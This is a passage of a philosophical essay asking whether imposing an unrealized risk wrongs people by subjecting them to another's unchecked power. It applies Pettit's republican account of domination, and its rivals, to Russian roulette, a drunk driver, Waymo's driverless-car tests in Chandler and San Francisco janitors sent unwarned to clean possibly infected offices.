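# Domination and subjection to others' power as the wrong in imposing risk

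## Why an unrealized risk might wrong someone

The ethics of risk concerns when people may expose one another to danger. Much of the discussion weighs how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what anyone gains from the risky activity. Some philosophers think this overlooks how exposing people to danger can wrong them even if no injury follows, because it gives someone who does not have to answer to them power over their safety. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (unconnected with the American party) that regards domination, roughly living under another's unchecked power, as a kind of unfreedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, applied this idea to risk, a connection they thought other philosophers had hardly explored.

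To impose a risk on someone, in this literature, is to make something bad more likely to happen to them. The definition covers both a deliberate shot and a careless swerve. A risk is pure, a term that goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson, when the bad thing never happens. Writers disagree about how strict the term should be. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, counts a risk as pure only if the person exposed also knows nothing of it. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, remarks that Thomson's cases fit this strict sense only if her phrase "unwanted outcome" includes fear and disruption as well as injury. The strict sense is useful for thought experiments because it removes any upset. The looser sense, which requires only that the risked harm never occurs, suits real complaints better because people who complain have usually found out about the risk.

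### Four cases

Two of the cases are stock examples. In one, a friend plays Russian roulette on you for fun while you sleep. The revolver has one bullet in its six chambers, but the hammer falls on an empty one, and you never find out. In the other, a drunk driver swerves down the road and narrowly misses you. The philosopher Rahul Kumar describes this driver as having "taken your life in his hands".

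The other two come from the news. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, began testing its vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Over the next two years, residents slashed tires, threw rocks and tried to run the vans off the road. Erik and Elizabeth O'Polka traced their anger to the day a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Elizabeth O'Polka told a reporter, in a story the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette ran as *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity* (2019). The danger was real, since a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe. Waymo replied that safety was at the core of everything it did and that most Arizonans had been welcoming. By then it had opened a commercial taxi service in Chandler, according to Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake*.

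In the last case, from March 2020, San Francisco janitors said no one had warned them that they were cleaning offices where people who had Covid-19, or might have caught it, had worked. One janitor, Elizabeth Carrion, earned $17 an hour and had a pair of gloves for protection. Her supervisor sent her to clean a floor for the second time that day, with a disinfectant she had never used, then called and told her to leave at once. Another supervisor later explained that Citigroup employees on that floor might have met someone with the virus. "So who guarantees my safety?" she asked in The New York Times' *They Clean the Buildings Workers Are Fleeing. But Who's Protecting Them?* (2020).

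The actual events were messier than the philosophical version. The Citigroup employees turned out not to have been exposed to the virus, so Carrion had been in no real danger. At another tower, 555 California Street, a Wells Fargo employee did test positive. The bank told the landlord, and the landlord told the cleaning contractor. According to the president of the janitors' union, the contractor then kept the two janitors who usually cleaned that floor away from it without saying why, and told the others nothing. Maheshwari and Nyholm place their cleaners in Amazon's San Francisco offices, whereas the Amazon janitors described in The New York Times worked in Seattle and complained about a disinfectant that burned their skin. The philosophical example is a composite in which somebody sends cleaners, without warning them, into rooms that infected people have used.

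### Harm, wrong and the puzzle

Harming someone is different from wronging them. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses a standard test for harm, on which an event harms you if it leaves you worse off, all things considered, than you would have been without it. A falling tree can harm you in this sense. Wronging you takes an agent who breaches what they owe you. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Rowe cites, described wronging as unjustifiable and inexcusable conduct that violates another's right. Either can happen without the other. If you justifiably fight off an attacker, you harm the attacker but wrong nobody. The friend with the revolver wrongs you, as nearly everyone agrees, but on the face of it leaves you no worse off.

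Many claims in this literature are about pro tanto wrongs. An act is pro tanto wrong if it has a feature that counts against it in a way that other reasons can outweigh. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, retells David McCarthy's example of someone who falls suddenly ill and, with no time to ask, takes a life-saving drug from another person's large stock. Taking the drug infringes the owner's right but is still permissible. Similarly, someone can call the Chandler trials pro tanto wrong without claiming that Waymo should have stopped them.

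The puzzle is how a risk can wrong someone it never harms. The sleeper, the pedestrian and the boy in the cul-de-sac are all unhurt, and Carrion did not catch the virus. If a complaint required a loss, the sleeper would have no complaint. Yet the roulette game has what Smith calls the telltale signs of a rights infringement: no amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could use even extreme force to prevent it, and severe punishment might be in order afterwards. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, makes the same point with an image from Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, that people who impose risks do wrong in casting the dice, whatever number comes up.

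This question matters beyond the case of the friend and the sleeper. Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, requires a foreseeable loss or harm before anyone has to pay, and John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict only conduct that harms others. These principles make it hard to justify compensating the sleeper, or stopping the friend, because of the risk alone.

### What the complaint could be about

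One answer is that imposing a risk on someone raises their chance of being harmed, even if no harm follows. Aaron James argues that people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to such risks. Another answer is that risk can cause fear, which may lead someone to put a new lock on the bedroom door or spend nights at friends' houses. A third is that risk takes away options. Oberdiek compares a risk to a trap on a path, which removes the option of walking there safely.

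The sleeper case is a problem for two of these accounts. Someone who sleeps through the danger and never finds out about it feels no fear. And Bowen asks which valuable option the shooter has removed from a person who is asleep and choosing nothing. The shooter risks depriving her victim of every future choice, but when the gun does not fire, all those choices remain. The appeal to prospects does better, because the sleeper's odds did worsen. But Maheshwari and Nyholm think James's analysis is incomplete, because he discusses how little control the sleeper has over the danger but not how much the friend has.

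The power-based answer is that you are wronged because someone else controlled your safety and did not have to answer to you for how they used that control. This fits how the people in the news cases talked. Neither Elizabeth O'Polka nor Carrion mentioned a probability. O'Polka objected that nobody had asked, and Carrion wanted to know who guaranteed her safety, a question she did not withdraw when the floor turned out to be clean.

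However, a few remarks to reporters are weak evidence for a moral theory, and they can be read in other ways. Carrion also said she would not have gone to the floor had she known, which sounds like a complaint about withheld information. Deborah Santamaria, a janitor at 555 California Street, said she felt as if she did not matter. A supervisor who was fully accountable to her could still have made her feel that way, so her complaint may be about unequal concern.

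Most people would give a simpler explanation of why the friend should not have played roulette on you, which is that he could have killed you. Maheshwari's 2024 paper defends roughly this view. It argues that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong, and that this explanation holds even when the gun doesn't fire. She counts the domination account, which she had written with Nyholm two years earlier, among the theories that locate the wrong elsewhere, though she thinks the two approaches can complement each other. A defender of the domination account therefore has to identify something that the simpler explanation misses. The most likely examples are Chandler and San Francisco, where people complained partly about who had decided.

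### Three claims to keep apart

Three separate claims are easily confused: that a risk is a harm, that imposing it is a wrong, and that the relationship between the two parties is unjust. Evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Philosophers have argued most over whether risk is itself a harm, and they have not settled the point. Claire Finkelstein argues that it is, because people prefer not to be at risk, and exposing them to risk thwarts that preference and so sets them back. Rowe replies that a risk cannot affect anyone's interests, so it cannot set them back. Suppose a shooter believes she has put one live round in a six-chamber revolver, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. She thinks there is about a 0.167 chance that she will kill a man on a bench, but that figure is only her degree of belief, which does nothing to him. The risk might instead be objective, as when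 a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire a gun at the man if number 13 comes up. If someone looking after his interests could predict perfectly that 13 would not come up, they would pay nothing to remove the risk. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that a pure objective risk can be a harm, given an appropriate understanding of objective probability.

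Bowen argues against treating risk as a harm, without relying on a theory of probability. Suppose electrocution is a harm of 100, and one victim is exposed to a 0.5 chance of it and another to a 0.25 chance. If risk is a harm that grows with the odds, then as a rough measure the first victim suffers 50 and the second 25 before any shock occurs. If both are then electrocuted, their totals are 150 and 125, but it is hard to believe that one is worse off than the other when they have had the same shock. Finkelstein avoids this by saying that the actual injury absorbs the harm of the risk, which brings both totals back to 100. But then the shock makes the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which is no easier to believe. This counts strongly against the idea that risk matters morally because it is harmful. Bowen still thinks risk matters morally, and the argument does not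 show otherwise.

To call the imposition a wrong is to say that the agent owed someone better. This can be true even if the act caused no harm and had no objective chance of causing any. Rowe himself holds that the shooter with the blank wrongs the man on the bench. Carrion's case is similar in one respect, because the order to clean the floor again came from worry about a virus that had never been there. If she has a complaint, it cannot depend on how much danger she was actually in.

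Calling the relationship unjust describes how two parties stand to each other over time. A cleaning contractor might be free to send its staff anywhere, tell them nothing and sack anyone who asks, yet out of decency never put any of them at risk. A republican would still object to the arrangement, even though the contractor has imposed no risk that could be called wrong. Conversely, the drunk driver wrongs the pedestrian even though they are strangers with no lasting relationship that could be just or unjust.

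A power-based view does not need the claim that risk is a harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination a moral harm, but they mean an objectionable relationship between people, and their argument does not require the sleeper to be worse off by Bowen's test. The view does need the claim about relationships, because that is the claim that involves power. To explain what is wrong with imposing a risk, it also needs the claim about acts and some reason why the one supports the other. The cleaners' case easily provides a reason, since the contractor already has power over its staff and uses it when it sends them in. The roulette player is a harder case, because he may have had no special power over you before he picked up the gun, and in Bowen's version the shooter never plays again. Either a few seconds with a revolver are enough to create an objectionable relationship of this kind, or his game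 is wrong for some reason other than domination.

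## Domination: living under another's unchecked power

Whether a few seconds with a revolver can create an objectionable relationship depends on what domination is. The best-known definition comes from Philip Pettit, though the idea behind it is much older. Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, led the modern revival of republicanism with the historian Quentin Skinner. He has reworded the definition several times since the 1990s, and the latest version is in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a seminar at New York University.

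### The master who never interferes

The Romans called a slave's master the *dominus*, and *dominatio* was the relationship that made the slave depend on the master's will. Its opposite was the condition of the *liber*, or free person. The law protected his ability to choose as he wished within a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted him to do. The slave had no such protection, and on the Roman view he was unfree however much latitude his master allowed.

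Suppose a master never gives his slave an order, because he is fond of her or too lazy to bother. She gets up when she likes and sees whom she likes, much as a free woman would. Republicans hold that she is still unfree, because everything she does depends on his continued fondness or laziness. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, uses slavery to test definitions of domination. If a definition misses the salient features of slavery, its defender must either give compelling reasons to think differently about slavery or drop the definition.

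The kindly master is a counterexample to the view of freedom as non-interference, which most people associate with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On that view, you are free in a choice as long as nobody obstructs any of your options. Berlin pictured options as doors and required all of them to be open, including those you don't want to go through. If only the doors you wanted had to be open, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees that every door must be open, but adds a doorkeeper who leaves them all open today and could shut any of them whenever he chose. Anyone who walks through does so only with his permission. Pettit calls this standby control, and freedom as non-domination requires that nobody have it, as well as that all the doors be open.

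Philosophers call the extra requirement modal robustness. "Modal" refers to what would happen in other possible circumstances, and an option is robust in this sense if you would still have it after a change in someone else's will. If the slave's master woke up hostile, and the law and everything else about her situation stayed the same, she could no longer do what she did yesterday, so her options were never robust. Berlin wanted freedom to survive changes in what the chooser wants, and republicans want it to survive changes in what other people want too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this perhaps the central insight of the revived republicanism. Republicans think it doesn't matter how unlikely the change of will is, although their critics dispute this.

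### What counts as interference

Pettit builds his definition from a single choice. A choice consists of options that exclude one another, together cover all the possibilities, and are up to the chooser. A difference creates a new option only if it matters to the chooser or by convention. Complaining to a newspaper by letter is normally the same option as complaining by email, but complaining becomes a different option if it carries a fine, because people care about fines.

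Another agent interferes with a choice by doing one of four things:

- removing an option, for instance by force or by keeping it off an agenda
- replacing an option with a different one, usually by attaching a penalty
- misrepresenting an option, through deception or manipulation
- credibly threatening to do any of these

A reward is not interference if you can refuse it, since it leaves your old options in place and adds another. But if you cannot refuse it, it reduces your freedom in the same way a penalty does, even if you welcome it.

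Risk falls under replacement in Pettit's definition, since he writes that someone can replace an option by making a bad consequence of choosing it more probable, even if not certain. A child who could play safely in a cul-de-sac can now play there only with some chance that a van will hit him, which is a different option. Whether a company that creates that chance interferes with him is less clear, because Pettit also requires that an agent interfere knowingly. Philippe Van Parijs, a political philosopher, drops that condition. Others, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, count only the removal of an option as interference, so on their view a penalty or an added danger would not qualify.

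### Power held at will and with impunity

You suffer domination in a choice to the extent that another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. An agent has this power if the interference depends on what the agent wants. Republicans also speak of interfering with impunity, which means that the agent would suffer little or no penalty for it. Pettit's 2024 version covers both points by requiring that the agent could interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger".

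Domination on this definition comes in degrees. Interfering may be psychologically easy or hard for the agent, and may carry more or less danger. The agent may be able to impose only a small penalty or to remove the option entirely. The power may last for years or exist only because of a lucky opportunity. Pettit therefore counts a mugger as dominating his victim, even if the two had never met before and the mugger generally has less power in society.

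If he is right, the roulette player's lack of any earlier power over the sleeper does not rule out domination. But this is among the most disputed parts of the account. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2019) argues that if a bare capacity to interfere is enough, the idea is far too broad to describe domination as people live under it, and that if the idea is narrowed to a complaint about interference, it loses what made it distinctive. Gädeke thinks one person's power over another amounts to domination only when background norms and practices authorize it, as patriarchy authorizes a husband's power, and no such norms authorize the roulette player's.

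### From a choice to a person

Many people have unchecked power over others in choices that hardly matter. Pettit allows that domination may always be pro tanto bad, but he thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it extends to a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone in it can have at once. His examples include speaking your mind, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs and owning property.

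In the 2024 chapter, he sets two conditions for people to have these liberties at once. First, people must be able to exercise the liberty at the same time, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road you like. Second, the liberty must keep its appeal when many people exercise it. This rules out a liberty to address an audience whenever you wish, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking too. Societies handle such cases with rules, like those of the road or of debate, and the basic liberty is whatever the rules leave each person free to do. The list of basic liberties therefore varies between societies, and ancient Rome's would differ greatly from a modern country's.

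Pettit holds that a free person is secure enough against other people's interference across all the basic liberties, and as secure as everyone else. He judges how much security is enough by the eyeball test. People pass if they can look one another in the eye and no one's power to interfere with them gives them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on the reasons people have rather than on how they feel, so a slave fails it even if she defiantly stares her master down, and a timid man passes it even if he cringes before harmless neighbours. Someone who defers to a friend to win his affection can still pass, because the friend's power to interfere is not the reason for the deference.

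The test does not require complete protection. People may need no protection against trivial penalties, and sometimes the prospect of being shunned is enough to stop the rich from using their power. The test does not require equal wealth either. One person may travel by private plane and another by bus, as long as their freedom to travel is equally secure.

It is less clear who decides whether a reason for fear is good. Bookforum quotes a formula of Pettit's that appeals to "the most demanding local standards", presumably so that a deferential society cannot pass the test by expecting little. In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) says instead that the people subject to an institution are naturally the ones to judge. These answers can conflict, because the timid man, if he judges his own case, may report a good reason for fear where there is none by local standards. This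 matters for risk because people exposed to a danger often disagree with the experts who assess it about whether there is anything to fear.

Putting persons before choices was a change of mind for Pettit. In the same paper, he says he may have given choice too large a role in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. Republicans had traditionally asked who was a free person, and free persons were supposed to be equally free. Adding up each person's undominated choices would not produce that equality, and it would be very hard to do because freedom varies in degree along so many dimensions.

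### From "arbitrary" to "unchecked"

In *Republicanism*, Pettit defined domination as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in some of the choices open to another person. The book connected the troublesome word "arbitrary" with the Latin *arbitrium*, meaning will or judgement, so interference is arbitrary if it depends on the interferer's will. But the same passage, as reported in an Il Sole 24 Ore column on Pettit, added that interference is arbitrary in particular when nothing forces the interferer to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected.

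Critics asked which interests Pettit meant. If he meant people's real interests, nobody could identify domination without first settling what is good for people. If he meant whatever people happen to want, whether they were dominated would change whenever they changed their minds. According to Blunt, Pettit replied in 2006 that he meant the interests people are ready to avow, whether or not those interests deserve to be avowed. By 2008 he was writing of "alien control", the control of your choices by an agent over whom you have no power. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he replaced arbitrary interference with uncontrolled interference, meaning interference that the person subjected to it does not control. The 2026 paper defines domination as power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will", and gives "arbitrary", in the sense of "unchecked", as the traditional word for this.

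A footnote in the 2026 paper explains why domination is "an arbitrary power of interference" and not "a power of arbitrary interference." The first phrase means an unchecked power to interfere, and people who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether someone has it. The second suggests a power to interfere without justification, and they may well disagree about that. The German philosopher Rainer Forst uses "arbitrary" to mean unjustified, but Pettit thinks he and Forst differ only in how they use the word, since such a power is unjustifiable because it puts one person in charge of another.

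The wording matters more when domination has to explain why something is wrong. If domination simply meant unjustified power, calling a risk wrong because it involves domination would come close to calling it wrong because it is unjustified, which explains nothing. On the later wording, someone can establish that a cleaning contractor has unchecked power over its staff without first deciding whether it wronged them by sending them to a contaminated floor.

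The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks that power stops being arbitrary once publicly known and impartially enforced rules constrain it, even if the people subject to it do not control those rules. He agrees with Pettit that slaves are dominated, since a master's treatment of his slave follows no such rules. They disagree about an idealized version of apartheid South Africa that Blunt describes, in which the white minority writes discriminatory laws and sets up independent courts to apply them exactly as written. Black South Africans would know exactly how the law treated them, and no official could do anything to them outside the rules. On Lovett's definition they would be free of domination, though he could still call the system unfair. Pettit holds that laws cannot protect people from domination if a powerful elite makes and maintains them, so on his account the minority would dominate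 everyone else.

Lovett accepts that his verdict on such cases is surprising but stands by it. He argues that not every injustice has to be domination, and that if being free of domination required popular control by definition, it would be trivial to argue that democracy is the best protection against it. Blunt replies with the example of a robbery. A gunman demands a passer-by's wallet, and his accomplice promises to hit him with a rubber cosh if he shoots after getting it. The rule is public, the enforcer is independent, and the passer-by can plan accordingly, but it is hard to believe that the passer-by is in nobody's power. The example seems to me to show decisively that rules are not a sufficient check, at least when the people who impose them on others also appoint the enforcer. A company that wrote its own safety rules and faithfully enforced them would be in a similar position towards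 the people it endangered.

### Who can dominate, and what they must know

You can live under domination without realizing it. Someone who learns that another person could, for a time, have interfered in their basic liberties will recognize that they were badly placed then, even though they felt nothing. So it doesn't matter in the roulette case that the victim is asleep.

The dominating agent, by contrast, has to know about its power. Pettit argues that someone who has the means to interfere but does not know it is not really able to interfere. Niko Kolodny, who thinks the underlying complaint is about inferiority to another person, replies that such power is likely to come to light. Pettit grants this but says it shows only that domination may well begin later. This condition excludes some people who endanger others. An office worker who does not know he has a virus endangers the cleaner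 who comes in after him, but he does not dominate her by doing so. Her employer might dominate her if it knows where the infected people have been and can send her there anyway.

Employers are often companies, and Pettit thinks a company can dominate people. For Pettit, a dominator only has to be an agent, meaning something that can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by how it represents them. A town council qualifies because it makes new plans as problems arise. A team of lifeguards has only a few ready-made plans, for a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current, but it too could dominate bathers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Pettit had earlier denied that teams of this kind have a will, but he drops that restriction in the 2026 paper.

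A group can dominate without any formal organization. When you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they dominate you if each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting you or telling you to leave. If none of them knows this, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate you.

Most republicans hold that only agents, meaning people and organizations, can dominate, though poverty, sexist norms and laws that favour employers make domination easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which software sets warehouse workers' tasks and can cut their hours or dismiss them, and the workers have no way to contest what it does. Some theorists see this as domination without a dominator. Republicans usually reply to such examples that agents dominate through systems, so in this case the dominator would be the company that runs the warehouse.

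### An employer who leaves its workers alone

Pettit's test case is an employer who could fire workers for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. The power to fire is a power to interfere, because the employer can use it to turn the option of opposing the government into opposing it and losing your job. If the law allows dismissal at will, only the employer's restraint prevents this. Speaking your mind is a basic liberty, so the employer dominates the workers despite never having fired or threatened any of them.

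On the view that freedom is non-interference, these workers are as free as those at a firm across the road where a law forbids political dismissals. Both groups may say the same things at this election. But if new owners who disliked what they heard took over both firms, they could dismiss only the workers without legal protection for what they said. A prudent worker at the unprotected firm therefore has a reason to watch what she says even now, so the workers there fail the eyeball test.

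A defender of Berlin could admit that these workers are vulnerable and still deny that they are unfree. Pettit objects that freedom would be a less important ideal if it were compatible with having a master, but this will not persuade anyone content with a more modest ideal. The power-based account of risk does not depend on Pettit's argument, because domination could be objectionable even if it were not a kind of unfreedom. Pettit himself sets the link with freedom aside in the 2026 paper when he compares domination with inferiority.

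A promise in the staff handbook would not end the domination if the company could withdraw it at any time. A law against political dismissals would, if workers could afford to go to court over it, and a strong union might have a similar effect. Good jobs elsewhere would also help, since on Blunt's definition the weaker party must be dependent, meaning that leaving would be unreasonably costly. Lovett's definition would change the verdict only if the rules themselves were oppressive. Suppose a law required every firm to dismiss anyone who criticized the government, and independent courts applied it evenly. The employer would then have no discretion, and by Lovett's standard nobody would dominate the workers. On Pettit's account, the lawmakers would dominate the workers unless the workers had an equal share in controlling them.

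The original employer may have done nothing wrong. It did not write the law on dismissals, and it may wish it did not have this power. Pettit accepts this. He holds that a complaint about domination must be addressed to someone who could put things right, often the state, but that no one need be to blame. Domination is therefore a condition people live in, and an employer can hold the dominating position without having acted.

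## The argument that imposing risk can dominate

An employer can dominate its workers without doing anything to them, whereas imposing a risk is something people do. Maheshwari and Nyholm try to connect the two. They hold that some risks are wrong to impose because whoever imposes them has unchecked power over other people's safety. They do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

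1. If someone has the power to interfere in your choices at will and with impunity, they dominate you in those choices.
2. Imposing a risk on you interferes in your choices, by making an option more dangerous or by hiding a danger from you.
3. Some people and companies can impose risks at will and with impunity, because the people exposed do not control whether they do.
4. So some of those who impose risks dominate the people they expose.
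5. They do so whether or not the risked harm happens.
6. It is pro tanto wrong to expose someone to a risk in a way that dominates them.
7. So some pure risks wrong the people exposed to them.

The first premise is Pettit's definition, which Maheshwari and Nyholm adopt without defending it against its rivals. The fifth follows from it, since someone's power over you does not depend on how your luck turns out. The sixth treats domination, a condition people live in, as a wrong that a person can commit. Maheshwari and Nyholm waver over how strong to make this premise. At one point they write that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. But in reply to the objection that this would make ordinary driving wrong, they suggest that driving is only pro tanto wrong and that its benefits often outweigh the wrong. The weaker version is enough for their argument, because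 they claim only that domination explains an important class of wrongful risks.

### Power, dependency and arbitrariness

Maheshwari and Nyholm give three marks of a dominating risk: the parties differ in power, one depends on the other, and the power is arbitrary.

The difference in power is clearest among the cleaners. A supervisor can send Carrion to a floor where she may catch a virus, but she could hardly expose him to the same danger without losing her job. In Chandler the contrast is less simple, since the residents who tried to run vans off the road endangered whoever was riding in them. The main difference was that the residents risked prison for this, while Waymo was free to put its vans on their streets.

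Republicans measure dependence by how hard it would be to leave the relationship. A swimming coach exposes pupils to some danger but does not dominate a pupil who can easily find another coach. Carrion could not refuse to clean the floor without risking her wages. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that her employer was legally responsible for her safety at work, so she relied for protection on the same party that could take it away. The O'Polkas had no contract with Waymo that they could end. They could have moved house or kept their son indoors, but either would have been a lot to ask of people who had never dealt with the company.

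Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control its use. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, driverless-car companies moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona because its rules were laxer, and no law there required anyone to consult the residents. Carrion's employer could also decide by itself what precautions to take. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare her with someone who runs the same risk of infection through her own carelessness. The danger may be identical, but the careless person controls her own exposure to it.

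It is less clear that Waymo could act with impunity. If a van had hit the boy, his parents could have sued, and that prospect gives a company a reason to be careful. But tort law requires a loss, and a near miss is not one. A company therefore pays only for the risks that result in harm. Liability is still a partial check, because nobody knows in advance which risks those will be.

Maheshwari and Nyholm make a difference in power the first mark of dominating risks, but they also allow for cases without one. When two drunk drivers swerve towards each other, each endangers the other and neither has more power. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that each dominates the other, and call this dominating risk imposition between equals. If they are right, a difference in power is not a mark of dominating risks, since some dominating risks lack it. The first mark then requires only that one party have power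 over another, which the first premise already required.

Philosophers disagree about whether equals can dominate each other. In 2018 Andreas Schmidt imagined a Wild West town where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first kills, and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing. Everyone there has equal, unchecked power over everyone else, and Schmidt concludes that the townspeople dominate one another. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, replies that calling this domination changes the concept more than defenders of the view have realized. The town lacks the things people object to in the standard cases of domination. Nobody there has a master or ranks below anyone else, and nobody has the special reason for flattering others that a slave has for flattering a kindly master. Usage is unsettled too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy used to define domination as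 an "unjust imbalance of power", but the version revised in September 2025 refers only to unjust power.

MacRae's objection is especially awkward for Maheshwari and Nyholm, who say that dominated people lose standing and may have to ingratiate themselves. Neither is true of two drunk drivers who endanger each other. Maheshwari and Nyholm would do better to require a difference in power for domination and to explain the drivers' wrong differently, for instance as reckless disregard for each other's lives.

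### The power to expose and the exposure

Maheshwari and Nyholm's paper mixes two complaints. One is that somebody has the power to expose you to danger whenever they like, and the other is that they have actually done so.

A farmer lives below a dam whose owner may release the water whenever she likes, and no inspector or court can stop her. She keeps the dam in perfect repair and never opens the gates. She has not exposed the farmer to any danger, unless the chance that she will change her mind counts as one, but he lives under her power. In the next valley, the residents elect the people who run their dam, an inspector can overrule them, and the courts punish any breach of the rules. One night an operator misreads a gauge and lets the water rise too high. The dam holds, but he has put everyone below at real risk of drowning. He had no power to do this at will, and he did not know he was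 doing it.

The farmer in the first valley can reasonably ask for someone else to control the gates, even though the owner has done nothing. People in the second valley can complain of carelessness but have no reason to object to how their dam is run. Carrion had both kinds of complaint. She was objecting to the exposure when she said she would not have gone to work had she known. Maheshwari and Nyholm read her question about who guaranteed her safety as one about the future, when the same people could do the same again, which makes it a complaint about their power.

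The difference matters because the case of the kindly master supports only the complaint about power. He could interfere but doesn't, like the owner of the first dam. Someone who imposes a pure risk is more like a master who interferes without doing any damage. Even if unused power is objectionable, it does not follow that exposing someone to a risk that never harms them is objectionable too.

Maheshwari and Nyholm say their account suits pure risks because what matters is the capacity to interfere, whatever happens afterwards. But if only the capacity matters, the friend with the revolver has already wronged you once he is standing over your bed with a loaded gun, and pulling the trigger would add nothing to the wrong. Most people would think much worse of him for pulling it. To explain why, Maheshwari and Nyholm have to treat exposing you to the risk as a use of his power, which requires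 the second premise.

Even so, Russian roulette is a strange way to use power. The friend decides whether you run the risk, but once he has spun the cylinder, he leaves it to chance whether you die. The drunk driver has taken your life in his hands, in Kumar's phrase, but the danger comes largely from his lack of control over the car, and that lack of control is most of what is wrong with what he does.

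### Does a risk interfere with a choice?

The second premise applies Pettit's account of interference. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that Waymo replaced Mr O'Polka's option of walking safely around his neighbourhood with a riskier one. Carrion's employers, by staying silent, kept her from seeing what her option of going to work involved. Pettit requires interference to be knowing, while Maheshwari and Nyholm describe both Waymo and the employers as negligent. These are less at odds than they seem, because Waymo presumably knew that an experimental van might nearly hit a child, even though it did not know that one would. Pettit also lists the opportunity to treat others' interests with "negligent indifference" among the ways one party can come to have power over another.

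It is harder to say whether a risk interferes in your choices if it affects all your options equally. In Pettit's typical case, someone attaches a harm to a particular option. Write P(harm | X) for the probability that you suffer the harm if you choose X. An employer who is ready to sack critics of the government raises P(harm | speaking out) but not P(harm | keeping quiet). The van similarly makes it more dangerous to play in the cul-de-sac than in the back garden. But a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that would kill everyone, gives you no safer option. If its probability is *p*, then P(harm | X) = P(harm | Y) = *p* for any options X and Y.

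Pettit counts raising the probability of a bad consequence as interference, but he does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is choosing something else, the threat of catastrophe does not interfere with you, because its probability is the same whatever you choose. If the baseline is making the same choice before the risk existed, the threat replaces all your options at once, so that walking to work, for example, becomes walking to work with some chance of dying in a nuclear war.

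There are good reasons to prefer the second reading. Pettit himself thinks that someone can replace all of a person's options at once. Gädeke reports in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that Pettit describes a mugger as turning options x, y and z into x*, y* and z*, where the star means "if the mugger allows". A master might also roll a die every evening and whip his slave if it comes up six, whatever she has done that day. The first reading implies that he has not interfered in any of her choices, because none of them makes a whipping more likely, and that is hard to believe. The second reading also fits the case of the sleeper, who is choosing nothing while the friend plays roulette. During the game, everything he might do tomorrow carries a one-in-six chance that he will not live to do it.

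A critic could say that the whipping is wrong because it is an assault, regardless of how it affects the victim's choices. Kolodny thinks that everything people call interference either invades someone's body or property or leaves them with worse choices than they are entitled to. Pettit says this is not very different from his own view. But if a catastrophe is objectionable because it invades people's bodies, the critic still has to explain what is wrong with the risk of an invasion that never happens.

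A danger that lasts for years also affects some options more than others. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Someone who wants to spend her savings at the end of the year has a 99% chance of doing so before any catastrophe happens. If she puts them into a pension that starts in thirty years, the chance falls to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The danger makes saving, training for a career or planting an orchard less worthwhile compared with enjoying what is available now. To that extent it counts as interference even on the first reading. A single danger that will be over by tomorrow has no such effect on choices that pay off after tomorrow.

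A drawback of the second reading is that anyone who adds to the dangers everybody faces would interfere with everybody, however slightly. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise, that whoever imposes the risk can do so at will and with impunity.

### Placating and avoiding

If somebody can endanger you whenever they like, you have a reason to keep them happy or avoid them. A slave with a kindly master may learn to guess his moods and adjust everything she does to avoid provoking him. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people exposed to dominating risks carry a similar burden. They borrow an example from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in which someone who fears being attacked in the street always takes expensive taxis or stays at home and misses out. A risk may remain pure only because the person exposed to it has given something up to avoid the harm, and counting only injuries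 would miss that burden.

But placating someone is different from avoiding them. People also avoid icy pavements and bears, neither of which dominates anyone. Placating makes sense only with someone who might change their mind in response, so it is much better evidence of domination. The cleaners who kept working because they feared retaliation from their managers were doing something close to placating. Maheshwari and Nyholm also count the attacks on Waymo's vans as ingratiation, but slashing a company's tires is hostile rather than ingratiating. The residents of Chandler had heavy burdens, including the threat of prosecution, but no one seems to have felt a need to flatter Waymo. By contrast, nobody could avoid a global catastrophe, so all people could do for their own safety would be to plead with whoever controlled the risk, or to resist them.

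Domination cannot consist in these burdens, since the sleeper has none of them. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, makes a similar point about the fear of assault that leads women in London to avoid jogging at dusk. Republicans can use people's fears to detect domination, but domination does not consist in them.

### Domination that was there already

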